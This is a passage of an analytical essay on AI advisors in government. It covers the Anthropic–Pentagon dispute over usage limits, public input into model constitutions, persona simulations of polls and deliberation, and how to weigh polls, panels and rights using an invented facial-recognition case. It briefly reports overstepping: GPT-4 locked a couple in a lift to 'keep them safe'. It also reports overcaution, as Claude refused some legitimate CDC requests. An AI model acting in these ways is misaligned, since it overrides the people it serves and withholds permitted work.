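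In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) criticise how Anthropic has changed Claude's constitution. The 2023 version borrowed from outside sources, including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a set of rules by Google DeepMind. Anthropic justifies the 2026 version with arguments addressed to Claude. Beltoft and colleagues think this removes part of the link between Claude's values and its users, which makes the document illegitimate. The criticism is fair for the UN declaration, but nobody elected the people who wrote Apple's terms of service. Giving reasons that readers can dispute may be better than borrowing a rule without explaining it.

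A published document also might not cover the model a government uses. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over who may set a model's limits reached two American courts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had since March 2025 been using a version of Claude built for national security. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for the mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the department used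 the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it.

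The government argued that a supplier shouldn't control what the military does. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department, and Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more practical version of the argument, that commanders can't be certain an essential system will be available when they need it if its maker reserves control over lawful military uses.

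Anthropic agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. But it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to select and kill targets without human control. It also argued that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful even if Congress had never considered it. Anthropic offered to help the department switch suppliers if it found the terms unacceptable.

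The department had used two different laws, so there were two cases. In California, the judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused the law on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. The judge also said the department was free to choose a different supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the government was expected to appeal.

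The second case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), had the opposite outcome. On 25 September, two of three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job and that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind.

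On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won against the broader measures, but the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

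Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. "All lawful uses" sounds like deference to Congress, and Waldron's argument would support it if Congress had debated the question and voted. Where Congress hasn't, the phrase lets the executive's own lawyers set the limit. Anthropic's terms would let the company set it, but the company can change its mind and had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. A statute would be better than either, because the people under surveillance could at least vote against the legislators who passed it.

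An ordinary policy advisor can run into a developer's limits too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A federal agency can get a supplier to fix such problems, but a disabled claimant has no one to ask for a fix when a model leaves their objection out of a summary.

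### Letting the public write the rules

One way to give such people a say is to let the public write the developer's document. In 2023 Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), around 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Software grouped participants by how they voted, and the organisers kept statements that had enough support across the groups. Anthropic then reworded these as training instructions and trained a model on them.

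About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's version performed about as well on language and mathematics as the one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on a standard test. But the organisers had to merge and reword the public's statements, which gave them the same power officials have when they edit a list of consultation themes.

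He and colleagues point out that the public also proposed rules that conflict. One was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers shouldn't train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A legislature's records help judges interpret a compromise like this, and higher courts correct the judges' mistakes, but AI training has no equivalent of an appeal.

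Even simple rules can produce surprising results when nothing specifies how to interpret them. In one experiment, He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple asked for the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model locked them in to keep them safe. It let them out only after deciding that holding them longer would do more harm than good. The rule's wording didn't settle how to balance safety against liberty, so the model decided that itself. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, rewriting ambiguous rules and specifying how to interpret them made different models agree more often about whether an answer complied. Agreement makes a rule more predictable, though the models could all agree on a bad interpretation.

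Beltoft and colleagues propose a standing process for countries that build their own models, using Denmark as their example. Any citizen could propose a provision or challenge an existing one, and a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would decide. Each provision would have one of three labels. "Settled" provisions would include basic human rights. "Contested" ones would record a minority version alongside the main text, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. "Underdetermined" ones would leave a question open for whoever uses the model.

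The second label deals with good-faith disagreement about rights better than a single text does. An advisor trained on such a document could tell a minister that Danes disagree about how much freedom a 14-year-old should have, and describe both positions. Outsiders could also see if one group's views kept appearing only as the minority version, which might mean the process was ignoring that group.

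No country has run this process. Beltoft and colleagues simulated it with 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee, half of it developers. The process reliably kept harmful provisions out unless more than 55% of citizens were trying to get them in. But the simulation assumed that every developer was honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious and developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, nearly every provision that passed was harmful. With three-quarters of the seats, developers could keep almost all harmful provisions out, but the public lost most of its power.

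The simulation also gave each provision a hidden label, harmful or harmless, which honest members usually recognised. Waldron's problem is that honest people disagree about which provisions are harmful. The results are therefore some evidence about sabotage, but very little about whether a committee could resolve a sincere dispute over rights.

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes that the public choose the values and experts do the technical work. He suggests that public input could eventually lead to public oversight, perhaps through a "People's Constitutional AI Council". The council would be most useful if it could hear complaints about how a model had applied its rules, since the couple in the lift did not object to the rule that a robot shouldn't let people come to harm.

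## Whether an AI can estimate these targets without asking people

Polls, mini-publics and oversight councils take time and money, while a language model can guess at their results in minutes. Researchers often do this with persona agents, which are language models instructed to answer as a person with a given profile, such as a 62-year-old shopkeeper in Busan. A department could question thousands of them about a disability benefit without contacting any claimants. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how far an advisor could trust the answers.

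### Personas that agree too much

Jang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, role-play 640 South Korean personas spread evenly across sexes, age groups, education levels and regions. Each persona answered eight questions from two national surveys by choosing between two positions, such as prioritizing the environment or economic growth.

Across demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the real figure by an average of 29 percentage points. Nearly every persona put flexible working for parents ahead of higher parental leave pay, compared with 61% of the people surveyed. The real totals all lay between 51% and 70%, so an advisor that answered "50%" to every question would have missed them by only about nine points.

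The personas also failed to show which groups disagree with each other. In 110 comparisons between groups, they got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. This is no better than chance, so they would not help a minister find out which groups would object to a policy. For example, personas over 60 were the age group least likely to support tackling environmental problems with tougher penalties, at 32%. In the survey, people over 60 were slightly more likely to support tougher penalties (53%) than people under 30 (49%).

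More detailed profiles didn't solve the problem. With no profile at all, the model missed the national totals by 41 points. Adding sex, age, education and region cut this to 30, but adding a life story left it at 31. Five other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1, missed by between 23 and 31 points. The errors were about as large when GPT-6-sol's personas answered the original questionnaires, which offered more options. However, Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and didn't test the strongest models, which might have done better with reasoning on.

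### What a simulation is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, got much better results. They measure a model's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate:

r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, and V is the average squared error from asking one random person. A poll of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, so the model is as accurate as a poll of V/G people. If a question splits the public 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the model is off by seven percentage points on both answers, G is 0.07² + 0.07² = 0.0098, and the model is as accurate as a poll of about 49 people.

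Each of their 16 models was worth between 7 and 49 respondents on 250 questions from polls held in October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended. On 961 older questions, the range was 6 to 23. By the same formula, the national totals from Jang's GPT-6-sol personas are worth about two respondents.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers asked for. Bang and colleagues asked each model to estimate the percentage of people choosing each answer, while Jang and colleagues asked it hundreds of times for one person's choice. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-4o-mini, 84 survey questions and 20 groups of Americans, such as conservative white women. Asking for percentages was more accurate in 77% of 1,680 cases. When the model played one member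 of a group 20 times, it often gave the same answer every time, because it tended to pick the most likely answer. If 60% of a group opposes a policy, for example, all 20 answers can oppose it.

The method can't explain everything, because Bang and colleagues also tried panels of 16 personas and don't report that these did much worse. Geography is probably not the main cause. Bang's new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model was more accurate, but GPT-6-sol still missed by 33 points when Jang and colleagues tried American personas on five questions. The model is probably not the main cause either, since a later version, GPT-6.1-sol, was as accurate as a sample of 24 respondents on American polls when asked for percentages. Jang's questions may be harder to guess because they mostly ask people to rank one worthy policy above another.

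Even the better results would make a poor substitute for a poll. The best model's typical error of seven points is enough to turn a narrow majority into a minority, and a tenth of the older questions accounted for half of its squared error. Other models can't be relied on to catch these mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, and combining all 16 models raised the value of the estimates only from 23 respondents' answers to 25. Tools that rely on agreement between models, like the Department for Transport's, may therefore miss errors the models share, although tagging a letter is a different task from predicting a poll.

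Models also represent some people less accurately than others. Bang and colleagues found that the best model provided only as much information as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys from Africa, Latin America and various other countries. Gong and colleagues found larger errors for conservative Americans. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites earlier work in Singapore by Tan and colleagues, in which simulated personas were more accurate when they were young, male, Chinese or Christian. An advisor that replaced polls with simulations would therefore estimate some citizens' opinions more accurately than others', which weakens the argument from equality for following stated preferences.

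Simulations are much more useful when the model is also given real answers. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as asking 31 respondents, and about 51 when it was given the results for half of the questions. The gain was largest for subgroups. The strongest model's estimates for a group were as accurate as asking 27 of its members, and 163 when it was given the whole population's answers. A department that has polled the country could use this method to estimate what pensioners think. The test covered 20 large demographic and political groups, so it doesn't show whether the method works for a small group like Irish Travellers.

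An advisor should look for an existing poll, which is cheaper, before it simulates a new one. Where a pollster had asked the same question within the previous five weeks, the old result was as informative as a new survey of 286 people, while the models' estimates were as informative as a survey of 18 to 86.

### Judging people's interests

A trustee's judgments are harder to check than a delegate's predictions. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) had language models play both roles for 100 fictional American voters whose biographies GPT-4o wrote.

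In the delegate role, a model read a voter's biography and a proposal, and predicted whether the voter would say yes or no. In the trustee role, it estimated how well each answer would serve the voter in each of the next six five-year periods, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers combined the six scores for each answer:

U = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + δ³u₄ + δ⁴u₅ + δ⁵u₆

The trustee voted for the answer with the higher total. The number δ sets how much the future counts. Suppose a model scores a carbon tax for a lorry driver, who pays now and benefits later, at 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and scores having no tax at 50 throughout. If δ is 1, the tax wins by 370 to 300. If δ is 0.5, it loses by about 82 to 98. In a simpler version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score, and the researchers varied the weight on each. They tried several wordings for both roles.

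The table shows the share of voters for whom each model supported more immigration into the United States. The long term has heavy weight in the trustee figures.

| Model | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 59% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 100% |

Acting as a trustee, GPT-4o mini rated more immigration as better for practically all the voters, 36 of whom were Republicans. The models also favoured more immigration when given no biography, so the trustee votes mostly repeated the models' default position. Across contested policies, trustee votes matched a model's default position 10 to 20 percentage points more often than delegate votes did. Votes cast for Republicans and people on low incomes accounted for much of this difference.

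The shift was sometimes to the right. Claude Sonnet's trustee was less supportive of a higher minimum wage than its delegate (28% compared with 36%) and more supportive of stricter rules on abortion (68% compared with 52%).

Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and climate change. Support for restricting carbon emissions was between 68% and 79% among the delegates and at least 98% among the trustees. GPT-4o mini was an exception because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

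But the models' default positions matched the experts' on all five topics. A trustee that ignored the voter and voted for its own opinion would have produced the same improvement, so the experiment can't show that trustees weigh evidence better than delegates. Showing that would require a topic on which a model's default position is wrong but its votes as a trustee are right.

The voters were fictional, so nobody could ask whether they would accept a trustee's judgment or check 30 years later whether it was right. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may have different defaults. An advisor should report the delegate's and the trustee's answers separately, so that a minister can see when a figure changes from 64% to 100% and ask why.

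### Debates that make little difference

A simulated mini-public would save even more money than a simulated poll. Jang and colleagues put their personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question, and had each persona speak once per round for three rounds. The results looked like deliberation, in that 35% to 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides on most questions, and the agents responded to each other more as the debate went on.

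The researchers then repeated the exercise with agents who could read only their own earlier statements, not each other's arguments. These groups reached nearly the same results. On whether to put the environment before growth, an average of 5.7 out of six agents ended up favoring the environment in both versions. In five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues was less than half an agent per group. Other agents did have some influence on individual groups, especially on the one question that really divided the personas, but most of the shift in opinion occurred without them.

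When the researchers added one line to the first-round instructions telling each agent which side it supported, the share that switched also fell from between 40% and 49%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 15%. Someone designing a simulation could therefore make the public look open-minded or stubborn without changing any arguments. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal this, because two other language models rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates for reasoning, respect and concern for the common good.

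Jang and colleagues next tried to reproduce South Korea's Deliberative Poll on the Shin-Kori reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey, selecting respondents to match the panel by sex, age and initial opinion. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's answer about the reactors. They also gave each agent short summaries of both sides' arguments. The agent then joined a debate in a group of six or wrote a monologue.

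The table gives the percentage in favour of finishing the reactors among those who chose a side.

| | First survey | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-6-luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
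| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 |

All six models finished with a majority for scrapping the reactors, the opposite of what the real panel decided. The real panel's balance barely moved during its discussions, but Qwen's fell by 18 points. The debates and monologues again ended fairly close together, at most nine points apart.

The models could have used the real panel's recommendation, since all six gave it correctly when asked directly, but evidently they didn't. When the researchers gave the power station a fictional name, no model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away.

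Another test suggests why the debates had so little effect. The researchers showed each agent the same argument against its position, with different labels. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 75% of the time when the argument had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, 18% when it was attributed to another participant, and 93% when it was attributed to the agent's own last turn. Real people can be stubborn too, but agents that switch sides four times as often for an unlabelled argument as for one from another participant aren't a good model of a mini-public.

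The simulation gave the agents much less to work with than the real event gave its participants. The agents read two summaries of about 340 characters each and had no experts to question. Their profiles also contained little detail, but where two groups in the real survey differed by more than five points, the agents still put them in the right order in at least 17 of 21 cases. This is far better than the personas did on the eight policy questions, perhaps because these profiles included people's political party.

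### Reactions to a briefing

A model might still be able to predict how people react to information, even if its simulated debates are unrealistic. Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using data from America in One Room, the 2019 Deliberative Poll in Dallas. They gave persona agents the participants' profiles and compared the agents' answers before and after a balanced briefing.

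The clearest failures concerned hostility to the other party, which five questions measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Hostility fell by 0.21 points among the real participants but rose by 0.50 among GPT-5.1's personas. It hardly changed with DeepSeek V3, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 it fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 points, five to seven times the real fall. Depending on which model it used, a government could have concluded that informing people makes them more hostile to each other or that it greatly reduces their hostility. GPT-5.1's personas did better on policy questions, but still moved in the wrong direction on 12 out of 47.

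Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The personas of GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile, a larger change than the real participants showed after a weekend of political discussion. Wali and Tayyab take this as evidence that political content triggers partisan stereotypes in GPT-5.1. The result also means that researchers can't assume a persona's answer changed because of the arguments in the briefing.

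The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the real participants discussed the issues as well as reading about them. When the agents could exchange views, GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on one of the five hostility questions instead of four, but Gemini's change grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. Three of the models answered only a sample of the questions for 100 personas. Newer models have since overtaken all five, so a government would need to repeat the test on whatever model it planned to use.

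### An assembly that never met

Developers can also train a model on simulated opinions, which makes mistakes harder to spot later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that large language models have developed consistent values of their own, some of them objectionable. They proposed replacing these values with those of a citizens' assembly, and tested the idea on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

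A larger Llama model simulated the assembly by playing six Americans with profiles drawn from census data. For each question, each of the six chose between two outcomes, such as a national carbon tax and a fall in global poverty. If four of them chose the first, the small model was trained to prefer it with a probability of two-thirds. The small model matched the majority's choice on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. It also showed less political bias after training.

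The six personas never received a briefing or spoke to each other, so the small model learned something closer to a simulated opinion poll than to a deliberative outcome. The 90.6% figure measures how well one model copied another. Mazeika and colleagues didn't compare the personas' choices with those of real people or a real assembly.

The researchers' instructions also influenced the result. The census doesn't record party membership, so they randomly made each persona a Democrat or a Republican. They told the Democratic personas not to assume far-left views and the Republican personas not to assume moderate ones. They may have had a good reason, such as correcting a bias in the larger model, but they still partly decided where the assembly's political centre would be. The method would be more convincing if the target were a real assembly's answers.

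### Rights in eight languages

An advisor that puts rights first doesn't have to guess what the public thinks, but its judgments still shouldn't depend on irrelevant details. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested this on 11 models. They took 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and had GPT-4.1 write scenarios in which a government limits each one. The limits were minor or severe, and the government acted in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. Translating the resulting 144 scenarios into seven more languages brought the total to 1,152. A score of 1 means a model strongly rejected the government's action, and 5 means it strongly endorsed it.

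Most models were more willing to accept limits on rights when asked in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5 differed the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Part of the difference could be due to machine translation, which Samway and colleagues checked by translating the scenarios back into English. If the effect is real, two officials in a multilingual country who ask about the same law in different languages could get different advice.

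The format of the answer mattered too. The researchers asked models either to pick a number or to write a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then scored. On 20 scenarios, they compared the results with the judgments of four people. No model differed significantly from the people when it picked a number, but nine of the 11 did when they wrote a paragraph, and most of those nine rated the restriction as more acceptable than the people did. Four people are too few to set a standard. Still, officials usually ask an advisor for a memo, and a model could pass a multiple-choice test but be much more accepting of restrictions in its memos.

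Instructions had the largest effect. Samway and colleagues told the models to be staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this moved the average score by 3.1 points out of a possible four. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which normally scored a cautious 2.27, endorsed almost everything when told to defend the government. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 2.4 under the same instruction. Arguing the assigned side isn't necessarily a malfunction. But the department that wants a policy may also write its advisor's instructions, and it could get a favourable opinion on rights without anyone outside knowing how.

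All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. This could matter to a disability claimant, whose case may rest on the right to social security. The difference may be justified, since governments can't provide every benefit regardless of cost.

The scores don't show which model is best at judging rights. A model that rejected every restriction would score a perfect 1, even though it would also reject quarantines during an epidemic. The scenarios describe "people" in general, so they can't show whether a model protects Travellers as well as their neighbours. The tests ran between June and October 2025, on models that developers have since replaced.

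### Agents that ask first

Most of these simulations predict a person's opinions from a few facts about them. The agents in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) instead interview someone and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. The Habermas Machine also starts from what people write, but it drafts statements for a whole group, while each of these agents represents one person.

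In the main experiment, 746 Americans helped divide budgets for AI safety. On privacy, for example, they split the money among consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Everyone tried three methods in random order, each on a different topic: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to represent them in a discussion, and telling a single AI system what they wanted and letting it decide.

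Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single system. On a longer questionnaire, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part. They closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, although one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled".

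This is a better basis for an advisor than a persona built from census data, because the person can say what matters to them and complain if the agent gets it wrong. A claimant who can't spend a weekend at a citizens' assembly may have time for an interview. But satisfaction is only indirect evidence of accuracy. The other four members of every group were simulated, and the study didn't test whether the budgets matched what a real group would have chosen. When participants were asked to imagine a discussion with other people instead, they were evenly split on whether they would prefer it to an agent.

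Having an agent listen to a discussion also can't fully replace listening to it oneself. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part themselves and 13.9 after sending an agent. The difference is small, and some of the change in both cases may be noise, since few people would give the same four percentages twice. If an agent changes its position during a discussion but its owner doesn't, it is unclear whose conclusion the advisor should report.

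Agents could also bring back the inequalities that a poll avoids. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied how the agents behaved. Agents told to write more, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers got budgets closer to what their person wanted, as did agents that spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than any of the other four models in the experiment, and Mistral Large had less. If people chose their own agents, those who could afford a better model, or knew how to instruct it, would get more of what they wanted.

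Anthis and colleagues suggest that limiting how much each agent may say could reduce this advantage, but they haven't tested such limits. A government could also give everyone the same model, but it would then be choosing the public's representatives. Agents can be too agreeable as well as too pushy. In an earlier set of 1,000 discussions, agents were asked to write a policy on groups of AI agents instead of dividing a budget, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed.

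## What to recommend when the three sources conflict

Officials can run a good poll, a good mini-public and a careful rights check on the same policy and get three different answers. An AI advisor then needs a rule for deciding what to recommend. It could follow the same source every time, rule out policies that violate rights and let the public choose among the rest, average the results, or use each source for the questions it is best suited to. It could also report the disagreement without making a recommendation.

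### An invented case

Suppose the police in an English city want to use live facial recognition. Cameras would compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, and an officer would check each match before stopping anyone. The city and the following numbers are invented.

- In a poll of 1,000 residents, 62% support the plan.
- In a Deliberative Poll of 200 residents, support falls from 58% to 44%.
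- In a one-month trial, the cameras scan 500,000 faces and wrongly match one in 10,000. That makes 50 false alerts, beside eight true ones.

The 95% interval is about 59% to 65% for the poll and about 37% to 51% for the panel's final result, so an informed public might still support the plan by a tiny margin. But the gap between 62% and 44% is too wide to be sampling error, and the panel's starting result was close enough to the poll's that the panel doesn't look unusual.

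Only eight of the 58 alerts, about one in seven, were right, even though the error rate was just one in 10,000. Hardly anyone who passes the cameras is on the watchlist, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

Real systems make fewer errors. London's Metropolitan Police had a false alert rate of 0.0003% across more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At that rate, the invented city would have had one or two false alerts instead of 50. The number of wanted people the cameras find varies much more. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, and police made 173 arrests. British Transport Police had an error rate about as low as the Met's but found nobody when they scanned over 330,000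 faces at London stations. Their only alert was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

### Following one source

A department that commits to one source in advance can't pick the result it likes afterward, and outsiders can check whether it kept its commitment. Each source has advocates who would rely mainly on it. The most ambitious proposal for using stated preferences is augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo introduced in 2018. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes it as using software agents to let people take part in politics more often and in more detail. Fishkin's work supports following a deliberative outcome, and Nozick's supports following rights.

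In the invented city, an advisor that follows polls recommends the cameras. One that follows panels recommends against them but warns that a narrow majority of informed residents might disagree. One that follows rights may reject the plan, but it can't determine whether the city should have a more limited plan or none.

This rule fails mainly because it wastes information. The poll's 62% probably includes people who would change their minds if they learned that six in seven alerts are wrong. The panel's 44% gives no extra weight to the people the cameras misidentify, and Lafont would add that most residents never heard the arguments that persuaded the panel.

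An advisor that commits to one source must also choose which version of it to use. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). It found that 64% supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it, while 59% thought it always or usually acceptable to use live cameras to find suspects. Policing Insight describes a survey of 1,001 people a year later, in which almost 80% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to search for people on watchlists, but only around 55% trusted them to use it. An advisor that follows "the polls" could honestly report any of these figures.

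### Putting rights first

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) defend a similar rule for settling disputes between people with opposed interests. They want a procedure that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They think a majority vote qualifies if a constitution protects basic rights and minorities that keep losing votes.

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas gave a deeper reason for combining the two. He argued that rights and popular rule depend on each other. A vote expresses the will of the people only if they can speak, meet and organise without fear of the state. Rights in turn need popular rule, because a phrase like "equal treatment" doesn't settle which differences between people matter, and the people affected have to work that out together. He gave the example of pregnancy and maternity rules that were meant to protect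 working women but had put some at greater risk of losing their jobs. He thought such mistakes would continue unless women helped to decide what equality required.

His argument applies most directly to cameras at protests. Privacy International (2026) warns that people who know they are being watched may stay away from a protest. If they do, opponents of the cameras lose a chance to persuade everyone else, and a later majority for the cameras has less authority. In the Home Office survey, 4% said they would completely avoid an area with live facial recognition and 17% would consider avoiding it or spend less time there, though 8% would be more willing to go. People don't always do what they say they will in surveys, but even a small effect could matter at a protest. The survey also found that 64% considered the cameras acceptable at protests, so a majority may accept a measure that weakens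 the process that gives its decisions authority.

Habermas's argument is strongest for the rights people need to take part in politics. It gives less guidance on questions such as how long the police may keep a shopper's image, and it doesn't settle whether a court or a majority should prevail when they disagree.

### How the necessity step narrows the plan

Part of the proportionality test is whether a less restrictive policy would work as well. Suppose all eight true alerts came from cameras at the main station and in the shopping district, which scanned 100,000 of the 500,000 faces. Switching off the other cameras would prevent 400,000 scans and 40 false alerts a month without losing any of the trial's true alerts. The citywide plan is therefore unnecessary, and the advisor can propose a two-site plan with ten false alerts for every eight true ones.

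If two of the eight true alerts had come from the other cameras, the two-site plan would be less effective and the citywide plan would pass this step. The advisor would then move to balancing and ask whether finding two more wanted people a month justifies 400,000 more scans and 40 more false alerts. The trial was also short. Cameras that find three people in an average month have about a one in 20 chance of finding nobody in a particular month, so the advisor should ask for a longer trial before concluding that the other cameras are useless.

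A narrower plan might also be more popular. In the Home Office survey, 70% accepted live facial recognition at train and bus stations and 61% in shopping centres and high streets, but only 37% on residential streets. While 79% thought it always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, only 36% thought so for low-crime areas. Even among those who had said police should never use live cameras to find suspects, 54% made an exception for murder. But nobody in the invented poll or panel voted on the two-site plan, so the advisor can't cite either result as support for it.

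A rights test should also cover who is affected by a system's mistakes. BBC News reports that eight out of ten false alerts by the Met's cameras involved black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends partly on what share of passers-by were black. If half were, and the cameras were equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people about one time in 18. If a fifth were, that would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

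The main problem with putting rights first is that the result depends on who judges the rights and how strictly. A court has found the Met's use of the technology lawful, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. An advisor that relied on this ruling might approve the citywide plan too. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, says in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the technology conflicts directly with fundamental rights, including privacy and peaceful assembly. These positions are compatible, because interfering with a right can be lawful. But Webster also had to ask how the government would measure necessity and proportionality, so an advisor would currently have to supply much of the standard itself. If several plans pass the test, someone still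 has to decide whether to use the poll or the panel to choose between them.

### Averaging the sources

An advisor that averages the sources uses all the evidence, and a small change in the evidence makes only a small change in the score. Civil servants already score options in this way when they compare things like transport schemes, and the British government published a manual on the method in 2009. Let w be the weight on the poll and 1 − w the weight on the panel. Combined support is then:

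62w + 44(1 − w) = 44 + 18w

This is more than 50 only if 18w is more than 6, so the plan has majority support only if the poll's weight is more than one third.

| Weight on the poll | Combined support |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 1/4 | 48.5% |
| 1/3 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 53% |
| 5/6 | 59% |

Nobody voted for these weights, but whoever chooses between giving the poll a quarter and giving it a half decides whether the cameras have a majority. The weight of five-sixths comes from counting every respondent equally, since the poll had 1,000 and the panel 200. The poll measures current opinion and the panel measures informed opinion, so the resulting 59% is not a good estimate of either. Counting respondents equally would make sense if both measured the same thing with different amounts of error.

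The panel's sampling error also makes the threshold uncertain. If informed support were really 37%, the poll would need a weight of more than 52% to produce a majority, while if it were 51%, any weight would produce one. Adding rights to the average would also require deciding how many points of public support a wrongful stop is worth.

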